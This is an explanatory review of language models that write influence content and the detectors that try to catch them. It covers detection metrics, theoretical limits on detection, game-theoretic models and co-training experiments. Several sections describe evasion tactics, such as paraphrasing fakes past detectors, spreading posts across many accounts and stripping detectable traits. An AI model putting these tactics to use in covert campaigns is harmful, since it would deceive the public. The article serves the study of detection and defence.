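# AI systems that generate and detect influence content, and the contest between them

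## What these systems are and how their success is measured

Influence content is text, images, audio or video made to shift what people believe or do, often while hiding who made it or why. An influence operation is an organised campaign that spreads such content, usually through accounts or outlets that conceal who runs them. Such campaigns are much older than generative AI. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used to be limited by automated accounts that repeated themselves and conversed poorly, and by human operators who wrote more plausibly but were expensive and slow. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, loosen both limits because they write fluent text for a chosen audience very cheaply. The same models can also sort posts into suspect and harmless, check claims against sources and draft corrections. One model may therefore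 write a deceptive message while others try to recognise it and reply to it, and the people on each side adjust their models in response to the other.

Pastor-Galindo and Nespoli (2025), in *Influence Operations in Social Networks*, find little consensus on how to describe influence operations. An operation need not involve lies. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of accounts, probably run from China, that joined a real American argument about building data centres. The network counted as an operation because it hid who its members were and what they wanted.

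### One post, from start to finish

Suppose an operation wants to weaken trust in the water company of Marlbeck, an invented town. An operator asks a language model, the generator, for a short post in the voice of a worried parent. The model writes: "My neighbour works at the water plant. They stopped testing for lead in March and told the staff to keep quiet." The operator publishes it from an account with a friendly photograph and a year of posts about school runs.

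On the platform, a second model, the detector, reads the post and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1, say 0.82. The platform's staff have set the threshold at 0.80, so the post gets a closer look.

An assessor, which may be a model or a person, then judges how much harm would follow if people believed the post, which is a separate question from whether the post is suspect. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) applied a harm model to 112 items that the British charity Full Fact had fact-checked and that involved, or may have involved, AI. It found a substantive potential for harm in 46 and little or none in the other 66. Of those 66, 24 were believed by too few people to matter, 19 concerned trivial topics, and 17 were only narrowly inaccurate. Fact-checkers had already chosen all 112 as worth checking, so the harmless share of everything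 in circulation may well be higher. The framework in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) has separate ratings for the strength of the evidence and the severity of the possible harm. The Marlbeck post would rate high on severity, since people might stop drinking safe water.

The next system is the responder, the model that answers influence content. It might attach a note with the plant's published lead readings for March and April. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes a fuller version of this job, which goes beyond labeling a post "false": the responder works out how the post misleads, collects evidence, and writes a correction that a reader can use.

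Finally, both sides can use the result. If the post disappears, the operator can generate another version and see whether it stays up. An operator who does this is called an adaptive attacker. The platform's engineers can add the post to the detector's training examples. Researchers can also develop both systems themselves, improving a generator and a detector in alternating rounds, which is called co-training.

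### Who runs the pipeline

Hardly anyone outside a laboratory sees that whole loop. Researchers training a detector normally include a generator in the pipeline because they need fresh, difficult examples. They know the correct label for each example because they made it.

An attacker's pipeline mostly generates content. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that small models running on ordinary hardware could keep up a steady output in fixed political personas, and noted that the same consistency may give the personas away. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that real operators combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models at different points in the work. Operators learn about the detector from what gets removed and what stays up.

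Platforms, by contrast, see posts but not the systems that wrote them. Much of the research on detection works from the same position. In *Multi-Agentic System Leveraging Open-Source LLMs to Mitigate Disinformation Threats*, Kula and Tamajka (2026) built a system of four models. A leader model puts a question to three annotator models, moderates a debate when they disagree, and decides alone if they never reach agreement. The system labelled 88% of 152 Polish texts correctly. Because the test used a fixed set of texts and no generator, this figure doesn't show how well the system would perform if a writer revised texts to evade it.

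A company that sells access to a generator can see the requests. OpenAI's published cases draw on them, and they show parts of operations that no platform could have seen.

### Authorship, veracity and coordination

"Detection" covers three largely separate tasks. Authorship detection means determining whether a machine wrote a text. Veracity detection means determining whether a text's claims are false, regardless of who or what wrote it. Coordination detection means determining whether several accounts are secretly run together.

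The Marlbeck post would fail all three tests if one operator were using forty accounts to spread it. But these properties can vary independently. A real resident might type the same rumour by hand and believe it. The water company might use ChatGPT to draft an accurate notice. And when a water main bursts, hundreds of residents will post much the same words within an hour without anyone directing them.

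Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, showed early that detecting whether a machine wrote a text is different from detecting whether the text is true. Their best style-based detector could spot a single machine-written sentence inside a human-written article with high accuracy, but it was only 71% accurate at separating true machine-written sentences from false ones. When the researchers changed a human-written article only by adding or deleting "not" in two places, accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. Their explanation is that people's style tends to change when they lie, whereas a language model writes in the same style whether the sentence is true or false.

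A detector can also learn a different task from the one its builders think it is learning. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, sorted news articles by whether they were real or fake and whether a person or a machine wrote them. In one set-up, people wrote half of the real training articles and ChatGPT wrote the other half. A detector whose fake training articles were all machine-written recognised only 26.19% of human-written fakes. One whose fake training articles were all human-written recognised 79.93% of human-written fakes and 20.44% of machine-written ones. The detectors had probably learned to judge whether an article was fake by whether a person or a machine wrote it.

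Those detectors are now old, but the confusion persists. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) tested 17 fake-news detectors on articles before and after a language model had paraphrased them. The paraphrased fakes were harder to detect in a set of COVID-19 stories. In a set of political statements, the effect depended on the detector and the paraphrasing model, and some detectors did better on paraphrased fakes than on the originals. If the detectors had been responding only to the claims, a faithful paraphrase should have made little difference.

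Human readers also judge a text's origin and its truth separately, and with different accuracy. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) used separate scales for the two judgements because a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, but a single real-or-fake question treats it as though it were. A companion paper, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), reports that readers of true machine-written items got the origin right 44.6% of the time and the truth right 65.8% of the time. The texts came from models that were already several generations old.

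Other detectors look for coordination, which *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) distinguishes from inauthenticity and from harm. Activists may coordinate openly under their own names, and one person with one fake account is inauthentic without coordinating with anybody. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) adds that some coordination through fake accounts is harmless, and that what counts as harm depends partly on who is judging. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) explains that these detectors use behavioural statistics to find activity so similar across accounts that independent people are unlikely to have produced it. This method has the advantage that nobody has to decide what is true, but an operator can evade it by giving each account its own voice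 and timetable. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect this of malicious AI swarms, which are sets of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and adapt towards a shared goal with little human oversight.

The three answers can differ widely within one operation, as a case from August 2026 shows. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from its website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, much of it genuine scholarship and some of it under the wrong author's name. An authorship detector should not have flagged those articles, and a veracity detector would have found mostly sound research. ChatGPT had written the social media posts that promoted them, so authorship detection might have worked on the posts, though a post recommending a real article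 need not contain anything false. The institute's purpose lay in a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia, and reading single texts would not reveal the link between the index, the copied articles and the posting accounts.

### What the scores mean

Most detectors give each item a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. Recall is the share of suspect items that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

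Neither number reveals how many flags are correct, because that depends on how common suspect items are. Take 1,000,000 posts of which 1%, or 10,000, are suspect, and a detector with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 9,500 suspect posts. It also flags 1% of the 990,000 innocent ones, which is 9,900. Of 19,400 flags, 49% are right. Now let the attackers rewrite their posts until recall drops to 50%:

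| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect posts flagged | 9,500 | 5,000 |
| Suspect posts missed | 500 | 5,000 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 34% |
| F1 on fakes | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The detector's decline does not change the number of innocent people in the third row. Perfect recall would raise the share of correct flags only from 49% to 50%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, with recall still at 95%, would raise it to 91%.

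F1 on fakes, in the last row, is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flags that are right (twice their product divided by their sum). It is low whenever either of them is low. It also depends on the proportion of fakes in the test set. The detector that scores 0.65 in the table would score 0.97 if half the test items were fake, as is roughly the case in many benchmarks. Some studies instead report macro-averaged F1, which averages the F1 on fakes with the F1 on innocent items, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

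AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random suspect item above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can mislead when judging whether one is fit for use, because it averages over thresholds that no platform would choose. If the scores of suspect and innocent posts follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of about 0.998 before evasion and still has 0.95 after it, when half the suspect posts get through.

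Detectors wrongly flag some people's writing more often than others'. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in authorship detectors, cites a 2023 finding that widely used detectors disproportionately flagged the work of non-native English writers. These writers' wording tends to be more predictable to a language model, and the detectors treated predictability as a sign of machine authorship. A false positive rate of 1% across a whole platform can therefore be much higher for some of its users.

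### What "keeping up" could mean

Whether defence keeps up with generation depends on which measure is supposed to hold steady as generators improve. The measure closest to laboratory testing is recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of suspect posts a detector catches while the share of innocent posts it flags stays the same. Studies of attacks often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts that the detector misclassifies. Wei and colleagues regard that as too narrow. A rewrite heavy enough to evade a detector may also lose credibility with readers, and amplifying a message through many accounts increases its exposure but makes the campaign easier to flag.

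Time to removal is another possible measure of success. If most of the Marlbeck post's readers see it on the first evening, a detector that flags it the next morning protects very few people, even if its recall is perfect. With long-running operations, the delay can last months. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports on an Iranian campaign that pitched articles to online publications under the names of seven invented journalists. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, and the company disclosed the campaign in October 2026.

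By then nearly 100 articles had appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, while the campaign's social media comments drew few likes, views or replies. Measured by audience reached, a crude operation with a good outlet is more successful than a sophisticated one without readers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the same pattern across the campaigns that OpenAI examined in that report. False stories placed in established media appeared to travel further than those spread by fake accounts. OpenAI also grades operations on the Breakout Scale, which categorizes campaigns by how far they have spread across platforms and into real communities. It put the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three, meaning the campaign was on several platforms and showed some signs of a genuine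 audience.

Influence content can reach people without measurably changing what they think or do. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that employed people to pose as Americans online, ran a large campaign on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, with no detectable change in opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout would not capture.

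Changed belief is the most important measure of success and the hardest to obtain. Olejnik and colleagues simulate the steps between a post and a change of mind. On their platform, a post can affect a simulated citizen only after a feed makes it visible, the citizen encounters it, and the system logs an exposure. A judging model then assesses the exposure, and a fixed rule determines whether the citizen's belief changes. The researchers run the same population again without the operators and take the difference between the two runs as the campaign's effect. They say the result does not estimate persuasion in the real world, where nobody can rerun the same month on the same platform without the operators.

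## What mathematics and game theory predict

Some questions about this contest can be answered mathematically, without studying a platform or its readers. One is where the contest leads if a generator and a detector keep improving against each other indefinitely. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) answered it for an idealised case in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two neural networks, a generator and a detector, as opponents. The researchers likened the generator to counterfeiters and the detector to the police.

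### A game that ends in guessing

A GAN's generator, G, turns random noise z into an item G(z), such as an image. The detector, D, receives either a generated item or a genuine one, x, and returns the probability that it is genuine. (High scores therefore mean "genuine" here, whereas the detector in the Marlbeck example gave high scores to suspect posts.) Both networks train on one quantity:

V = average of log D(x) over genuine items + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated items

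Training adjusts the detector to raise V and the generator to lower it. Each logarithm is 0 when the detector is certain and right, and falls without limit as the detector grows more certain of a wrong answer, so confident mistakes lower V the most.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for a fixed generator, the best possible detector gives item x the score p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) is how often the genuine source produces x and q(x) is how often the generator does. If a sentence makes up 3 in every million genuine posts and 1 in every million generated ones, its score is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The generator's only optimum is to produce every sentence exactly as often as the genuine source does. Then p equals q everywhere, so every score is 1/2 and the detector is guessing.

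If the game is played to the end, it therefore produces a perfect generator and a useless detector. Researchers who train the two together to get a better detector are relying on the game not reaching that point.

In practice, training rarely converges. The convergence proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the detector reaches its best response before each small change to the generator. Real networks meet neither condition, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual method of updating the two networks in turn as practical but not guaranteed to reach the solution. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated detector may settle on a few outputs and repeat them, a failure now called mode collapse.

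Text made the training even harder. With images, the detector's error can travel back to the generator as a small correction, such as making a pixel slightly darker. A text generator calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one, and a correction can't change "water" into a slightly different word the way it can darken a pixel. According to the *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021), picking a word also worsens mode collapse, because many different internal states can lead to the same word. Researchers turned to reinforcement learning, which uses the detector's output as a reward, but the results were poor for years. In *Training language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trained a text GAN without first training it as an ordinary language model, and it performed about as well as one. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom,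 Dray and colleagues (2020) found that the normal way of sampling words destabilised the training. They outperformed ordinary training on three tasks by keeping the generator close to its most likely choices.

### A ceiling on detection from one text

The models behind chatbots learned mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, without a detector as an opponent, so the GAN result doesn't show how detectable their output is. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked more generally how well the best possible detector can distinguish any source of human text from any source of machine text, however those sources came about.

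How well a detector can tell machine posts from human posts depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. TV is the largest difference between the sources in the probability of producing a text from any given set. If 60% of machine posts and 50% of human posts have some trait, and the posts are otherwise alike, TV is 0.1. TV is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text.

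A detector with a threshold flags some set of texts, so its recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Plotting the highest permitted recall against every false positive rate and taking the area underneath gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is close to guessing. With a TV of 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. For a platform, the limit on recall matters more. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall cannot exceed 11% when TV is 0.1, or 51% when TV is 0.5. Among a million posts of which 1% are suspect, a detector at the 11% limit would flag 11,000, 1,100 of them correctly.

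The formula is sound, but the prediction that detection will get worse also depends on the assumption that more advanced models lower TV. Sadasivan and colleagues found this intuitive but hard to test, because there are too many possible texts to count how often each occurs. They tested it on an artificial language small enough for an exact calculation, and on four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after sorting its vocabulary into five groups. In both cases, TV fell as the models grew.

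Later work suggests that detectability depends on how a company trains its model as well as how capable the model is. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) found that training models on human ratings of their answers improved the answers but also made them longer, more repetitive and easier for both types of detector to catch. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026), two commercial detectors rated text from models without chatbot training as far more human than text from the chatbot versions. An operator can also lower TV deliberately. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that further training on social media posts cut the accuracy of a specially fitted detector by nearly 30 percentage points. The company that runs a model can raise TV with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the output.

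Nobody knows the total variation distance between human writing and a current model's writing. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives methods for estimating the distance between two language models by querying both, but human writing as a whole can't be queried for its next word.

It may be wrong to treat human writing as a single source. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that a university marking an essay doesn't know how that student writes. Suppose the TV between the model's writing and that of 10% of students is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine essays must then flag at least 75% of those students' own essays, which is 7.5% of all honest essays even if it flags no one else's. If the university instead limits the false positive rate to 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 6%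 of machine essays. Garland chose the numbers for illustration, but the trade-off would remain even if models never improved again. It applies to a detector that sees only one text, and platforms usually have more information.

### Adding up many posts

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula but disputed the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it. Their motivating example is a Twitter account that may be a bot. A detector can pool the account's posts, and small differences between human and machine text add up as long as the total variation distance (TV) between them is above zero.

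Suppose a detector scores posts only by whether they have the trait that appears in 60% of machine posts and 50% of human ones. In a random pair of one machine post and one human post, the machine post scores higher 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), and the two tie 50% of the time. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. Reaching the ceiling of 0.595 would require a tenth of machine posts to contain something no person writes, and a tenth of human posts to contain something no machine writes.

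In 100 independent posts from each account, the trait appears in an average of 50 posts for the human account and 60 for the machine account, and chance typically shifts each count by about 5. The gap between the averages is now about twice that variation, and AUROC rises to about 0.92.

| Posts per account | AUROC | Recall at a false positive rate of about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 5% |
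| 100 | 0.92 | 38% |
| 300 | 0.99 | 87% |

The last column improves much later than the middle one. A platform that can tolerate few false accusations would need several hundred posts from an account before this trait helped much.

Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number of posts needed. They also tested pooling on real text, and a simple detector's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If the scores followed bell curves, a second equally informative text would raise the AUROC to only about 81%, so pooling may not fully explain the increase.

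The calculation depends on the posts being independent, and posts from one account seldom are. Someone who writes ten replies in one argument repeats words and opinions, so the replies carry less information than ten unrelated posts. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to this case and find that it requires more samples.

Garland's objection also applies here, and it is more serious. If a person happens to use the trait in 60% of their posts, the detector in the table would flag them 38% of the time after 100 posts and 87% after 300. Collecting more posts reduces errors due to chance, but it makes this error more likely.

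An operator can respond by using more accounts with fewer posts each. Spreading 100 posts over 100 accounts, instead of posting them all from one, moves the detector from the third row of the table back to the first. But each account has to be set up, and one that posts less reaches fewer people. *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) describes the trade-off for a single bot, which gains influence by posting more but also becomes easier to detect. Coordination detection tries to identify which accounts belong together, so that the platform can pool their posts again.

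The operator might also remove the trait. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, analyse a game in which an attacker may alter a sequence of symbols by a limited amount before a defender decides which source it came from. Their "security margin" is the largest alteration that still leaves the sources distinguishable. For a yes-or-no trait, it is the difference between the rates at which the trait appears in the two sources, here 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. An operator who removes the trait from 10 of every 100 posts therefore erases the signal, and the defender cannot recover it by collecting more posts.

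The operator has to choose those ten changes carefully, because adding the trait where it is absent and removing it where it is present in a random tenth of the posts would lower its rate only from 60% to 58%. The attacker in this game knows what genuine sequences look like, and the defender looks only at how often each symbol occurs, ignoring order and context. Real detectors use thousands of features, and an operator may not know which ones matter. In an earlier paper, *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013), Barni and Tondi found that the game favours the attacker more when both sides must learn about the genuine source from samples, although the 2014 paper shows that the security margin stays the same.

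### Who moves first, and who learns

How much the operator knows depends partly on the order of moves. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant then changes whatever is worth changing to get a better classification. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds to it. Publishing a detector likewise commits its developer to a choice that the operator can respond to.

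The leader can still plan for the response. If an operator can easily lower any post's suspicion score by 0.10, a platform that wants to catch every post that originally scored 0.80 or higher can flag at 0.70, but it will also flag more innocent posts. This works only if the platform knows how much effort each change takes the operator. Rewording a post used to take someone's time and now takes almost no effort, so I expect platforms to get more from features that are still hard to fake, such as a long account history.

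Feedback helps the operator even when the detector is secret. If a detector catches 95% of rewrites, and each rewrite's chance of passing is independent of the others, the odds are better than even that at least one of 14 attempts will pass. An operator with a private copy of the detector can make those attempts unseen. On a platform, each attempt is a post that staff can examine, and after a failed one the operator may lose an account and the detector may gain a training example.

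Keeping a classifier secret can also make it less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that hides its scoring rule while applicants try to infer it from other people's results. The resulting change in the lender's error rate, called the "price of opacity", can be large because the lender can no longer predict how applicants will respond. This finding applies only partly to detectors of influence content. Much of the harm in the lending case comes from creditworthy applicants who guess the rule wrongly and are refused. Ordinary residents of Marlbeck don't edit their posts to satisfy a detector, so a platform has less to lose by keeping its detector secret.

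Retraining lets the defender learn too. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the defender doesn't know how hard it is for the other side to alter its material, and sees only the altered version. It deploys a classifier, observes the response and adjusts in the next round. Over many rounds, it aims to do nearly as well as the best single classifier it could have used throughout. Matching that classifier is reassuring only if it would have worked reasonably well, and a new generator can change which classifier works well.

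Some formal models come closer to influence operations. In *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks* (2018), the defender sets a detector for each account, and the attacker then chooses the content and the account from which it will spread. The defender has to limit malicious content without blocking too much harmless content. In *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (2018), the defender wins if the content never reaches a minimum audience, or if a monitor detects it before it has spread past a set limit, so detection has to be fast as well as accurate. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) puts language models on both sides. The sender chooses a prompt by anticipating how the receiver's model will respond to the resulting message. The equilibrium depends on how two particular models behave, so it is harder to derive a result as general as the TV bound.

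These models tend to assume that attackers and defenders know a lot about each other. The attacker in the social network game knows every detector's settings. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes Stackelberg models in which the attacker sees the defender's model and the defender knows the attacker's costs and options, and other models in which both move at once. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) traces the assumption of shared knowledge to a pioneering 2004 model and calls it unrealistic for security. Assuming an all-knowing attacker is sensible when designing defenses for the worst case, but it is a poor way to predict what an operator who sees only what gets removed will achieve.

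### Messages, truth and coordination

An influence operation can't copy its genuine source completely, as a GAN's generator tries to, because it has a message to spread. If its posts matched those of Marlbeck's residents perfectly, they would mention lead in the water as rarely as the residents do. Suppose residents mention it in 1% of their posts and the operation's accounts in 20%. That difference alone puts the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of posts at 0.19 or more. Over 50 posts, an operation's account would average ten mentions, while a resident would usually make one or none. The operator can hide this by adding posts about subjects like school runs, but this dilutes the message.

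The subject of the posts is weak evidence by itself, since a real campaigner for clean water would stand out in the same way. It is harder to tell the operation's posts about lead from sincere ones. The operator has to keep the claim but can change the wording freely. If keeping the claim made evasion harder, rewrites that preserved more of the original should be easier to detect. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested this on rewrites designed to evade detectors and found no correlation between how faithful they were and how human they scored on the detectors. If that holds more widely, the need to carry a message limits what an operation talks about much more than how it words each post.

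The TV bound and the many-samples reply both compare human text with machine text, so neither is about whether the text is true. Even a perfect imitation of human writing would not change the plant's lead readings. The bound limits detectors that see only the text, but a fact-checker can also consult the readings. Extra evidence can never reduce the TV distance between two sources, and good evidence can greatly increase it.

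Coordination can be detectable even when each account looks human on its own. Suppose genuine users each post once a day, at an hour that is equally likely to be any of the 24 and independent of other users' hours. A single account that posts in the same pattern has a TV of 0 from a genuine one. But if one operator makes two such accounts post in the same hour every day, their hours always match, whereas those of two unrelated people match on an average of one day in 24. The TV between the two kinds of pair is therefore 23/24, or about 0.96, after a single day. The operator can remove this signal by choosing each account's hour independently, but then loses whatever the simultaneous posting was meant to achieve.

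## Experiments that train a generator and a detector against each other

Researchers who co-train a generator and a detector for a few rounds hope that the detector will learn something useful long before the theoretical end point, where it can only guess. To find out whether either model has improved, they have to test each against opponents it didn't train with, because the models' scores against each other can't show this. If the detector catches 60% of the generator's fakes in both the first and fifth rounds, both models may have improved a lot, or neither may have improved at all.

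### Early attempts

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) described the contest as a game between an adversary who writes false stories and a verifier who tries to recognise them. They expected an "arms race" in which progress on one side forces progress on the other. Their model, Grover, could write a news article from a headline, a date and the name of a news site. Paid online workers rated human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness on average, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten it.

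The researchers then trained several detectors on 5,000 of Grover's articles. The best detector built on another model distinguished Grover's articles from human-written ones with 73% accuracy, and a detector built on Grover reached 92%. Despite the paper's title, the detectors identified authorship. The researchers kept Grover fixed while training the detectors, so this wasn't co-training.

In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) trained both sides, again for authorship detection. A fixed language model generated the machine text by continuing the openings of 160,000 human documents. A paraphraser rewrote this text, and its reward was the detector's estimated probability that a person had written the result. The detector then trained on the human text, the machine text and the rewrites, and the cycle repeated until the detector stopped improving on a separate set of documents. When GPT-3.5-Turbo,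 which was not used in training, did the paraphrasing, the detector's AUROC was 31.64% higher than the best existing detector's. All the models involved are now long out of date.

In *LLM-GAN*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to judging whether content is true. They prompted a single language model to act as both generator and detector and to explain its verdicts, and they reported gains in both the verdicts and the explanations. In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, Tian, Ho and Chen (2025) objected that this work had evaluated only the detector. They built their own system and evaluated both the generator and the detector.

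### One round of SALF

The system, called SALF, improves the written instructions (prompts) given to each language model and leaves the models' weights unchanged.

A round begins with a false article. The generator, DeepSeek V3, rewrites it to be more believable while keeping its meaning. Copies of a second model, GPT-4o mini, then debate whether the article is true, three on each side. They make opening statements, question and rebut each other, and give closing statements. A judge, also a language model, reads the transcript and declares the article true or false.

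In ordinary training, a formula measures the model's error (the loss), and calculus gives the direction to adjust each weight to reduce it (the gradient). SALF uses written comments in place of both. One model reads the article and the debate and describes the weaknesses the debaters exposed. A second model call turns this criticism into suggested changes to the generator's prompt, and a third rewrites the prompt. The process uses about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per article, so it costs little to run.

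SALF changes the detector's prompt only after the detector misses a fake article. It then extracts the deceptive strategy from the generator's prompt and adds it to the instructions of the debaters who argue that the article is false.

Two reward functions keep score:

Detector's reward = 1 − average of E

Generator's reward = average of [αE + (1 − α)S]

E is 1 if a rewritten fake evades the detector and 0 otherwise. S is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the rewrite keeps the original meaning, and it stands in for an operator's need to deliver a particular message. The weight α is 0.5. After the first round on GossipCop, a collection of English celebrity news, 55.13% of the rewrites evaded the detector and S averaged 0.8963, so the generator's reward was 0.5 × 0.5513 + 0.5 × 0.8963 = 0.7238. The baseline for comparison is 0.5, which a generator would earn by returning every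 fake unchanged, even if none evaded the detector.

The rounds end when neither reward rises by more than a chosen amount, such as 0.05, or when they reach a preset limit.

### Whether both sides improved

Tian and colleagues gave the rewritten fakes to five fixed detectors. Two were language models given only a prompt. ENDEF is a smaller model trained on labelled news, ARG combines such a model with a language model's reasoning, and ARG-D is a version of ARG that needs less computation. The table shows each detector's F1 on fakes for GossipCop and Weibo21, a collection of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo.

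| Detector | Weibo21, original | Weibo21, rewritten | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.673 | 0.186 | 0.452 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.723 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.119 |
| ENDEF | 0.711 | 0.495 | 0.611 | 0.587 |
| ARG | 0.764 | 0.552 | 0.656 | 0.565 |
| ARG-D | 0.745 | 0.360 | 0.619 | 0.501 |

F1 fell by an average of 53.4% of its starting value on Weibo21 and 34.2% on GossipCop. The language models without special training did worst. DeepSeek V3 ended with the lowest score on both collections, even though it had written the rewrites itself. Grover had been the best detector of its own articles, but it had learned from 5,000 labelled examples and only had to recognise machine authorship. DeepSeek V3 had to decide whether a story was true, without any such training.

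The rewriting seems to have worked mostly by changing the tone. In the published example, the generator replaces emotional phrases with neutral ones and adds "reportedly", but keeps the story the same. In one failed rewrite, it embellished a celebrity break-up with a quarrel in an organic grocery store and a basket of imported avocados, which made the story easier to recognise as false.

The detector gained much less. Its recall on the first round's rewritten fakes rose from 16.5% to 21.7% on Weibo21 and from 44.9% to 53.4% on GossipCop, so it still missed most of them on Weibo21 and nearly half on GossipCop. The paper's abstract reports a detector improvement of "up to 7.7%" alongside the generator's 53.4% and 34.2%, but these figures use different scales. The detector's figure is a rise of 7.7 points in F1, from 0.619 to 0.696, while the generator's figures are percentages of its starting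 value. As a percentage of its starting value, the detector's F1 rose by 26% on Weibo21 and 12% on GossipCop.

The detector's test also appears to have contained only fakes. Accuracy equals recall in every case, as it must when there are no genuine items, and the F1 scores are exactly what the recall figures produce if every flag is correct. A detector that called everything false would have scored 100%. Debaters who have just read a description of the generator's tricks may also start to see them in true articles, which a test containing only fakes could not reveal. On a platform with 10,000 fake posts among 1,000,000, the 5.2-point rise in recall on Weibo21 would catch 520 more fakes. If the false positive rate also rose by 0.1 percentage points, the detector would flag 990 more genuine posts.

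A bigger problem for the claim that the two sides evolve together is that SALF gives the detector new knowledge by copying the strategy from the generator's prompt, which a platform would never see. A company that sells access to a generator might see the prompt, but only if the operator used that company's model.

A second round reduced ARG's F1 from 0.552 to 0.516 on Weibo21 and from 0.565 to 0.504 on GossipCop. This drop was much smaller than the first on Weibo21, but still two-thirds as large on GossipCop. The generator's reward on GossipCop rose by only 0.0154, and Tian and colleagues concluded that the system had nearly reached its stopping point. But their rule requires both rewards to stall. The detector's reward on GossipCop had risen by 0.085 in the first round, well above the 0.05 threshold, and they report no second round for it. The evidence for co-evolution is therefore limited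 to two rounds of improvement by the generator and one by a detector that had inside information.

The researchers also asked people to classify 100 rewritten fakes and 100 real items from each collection as real or fake. On Weibo21, the evaluators' F1 on fakes was 0.708 for the original fakes and 0.507 for the rewritten ones. If both tests contained equal numbers of real and fake items, the evaluators caught about 67% of the originals and 40% of the rewrites. The evaluators also judged that 98% of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

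The reported fall on GossipCop is much larger, from 0.615 to 0.214, but the starting figure is doubtful. With 100 items of each kind, an F1 of 0.615 would limit accuracy to about 72%, but the paper reports 81.2%. Either the evaluators saw the original fakes in a different mix, or one of the numbers is wrong. The paper's limitations section is also confusing because it refers to "the absence of direct human evaluation".

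### Training a detector to ignore style

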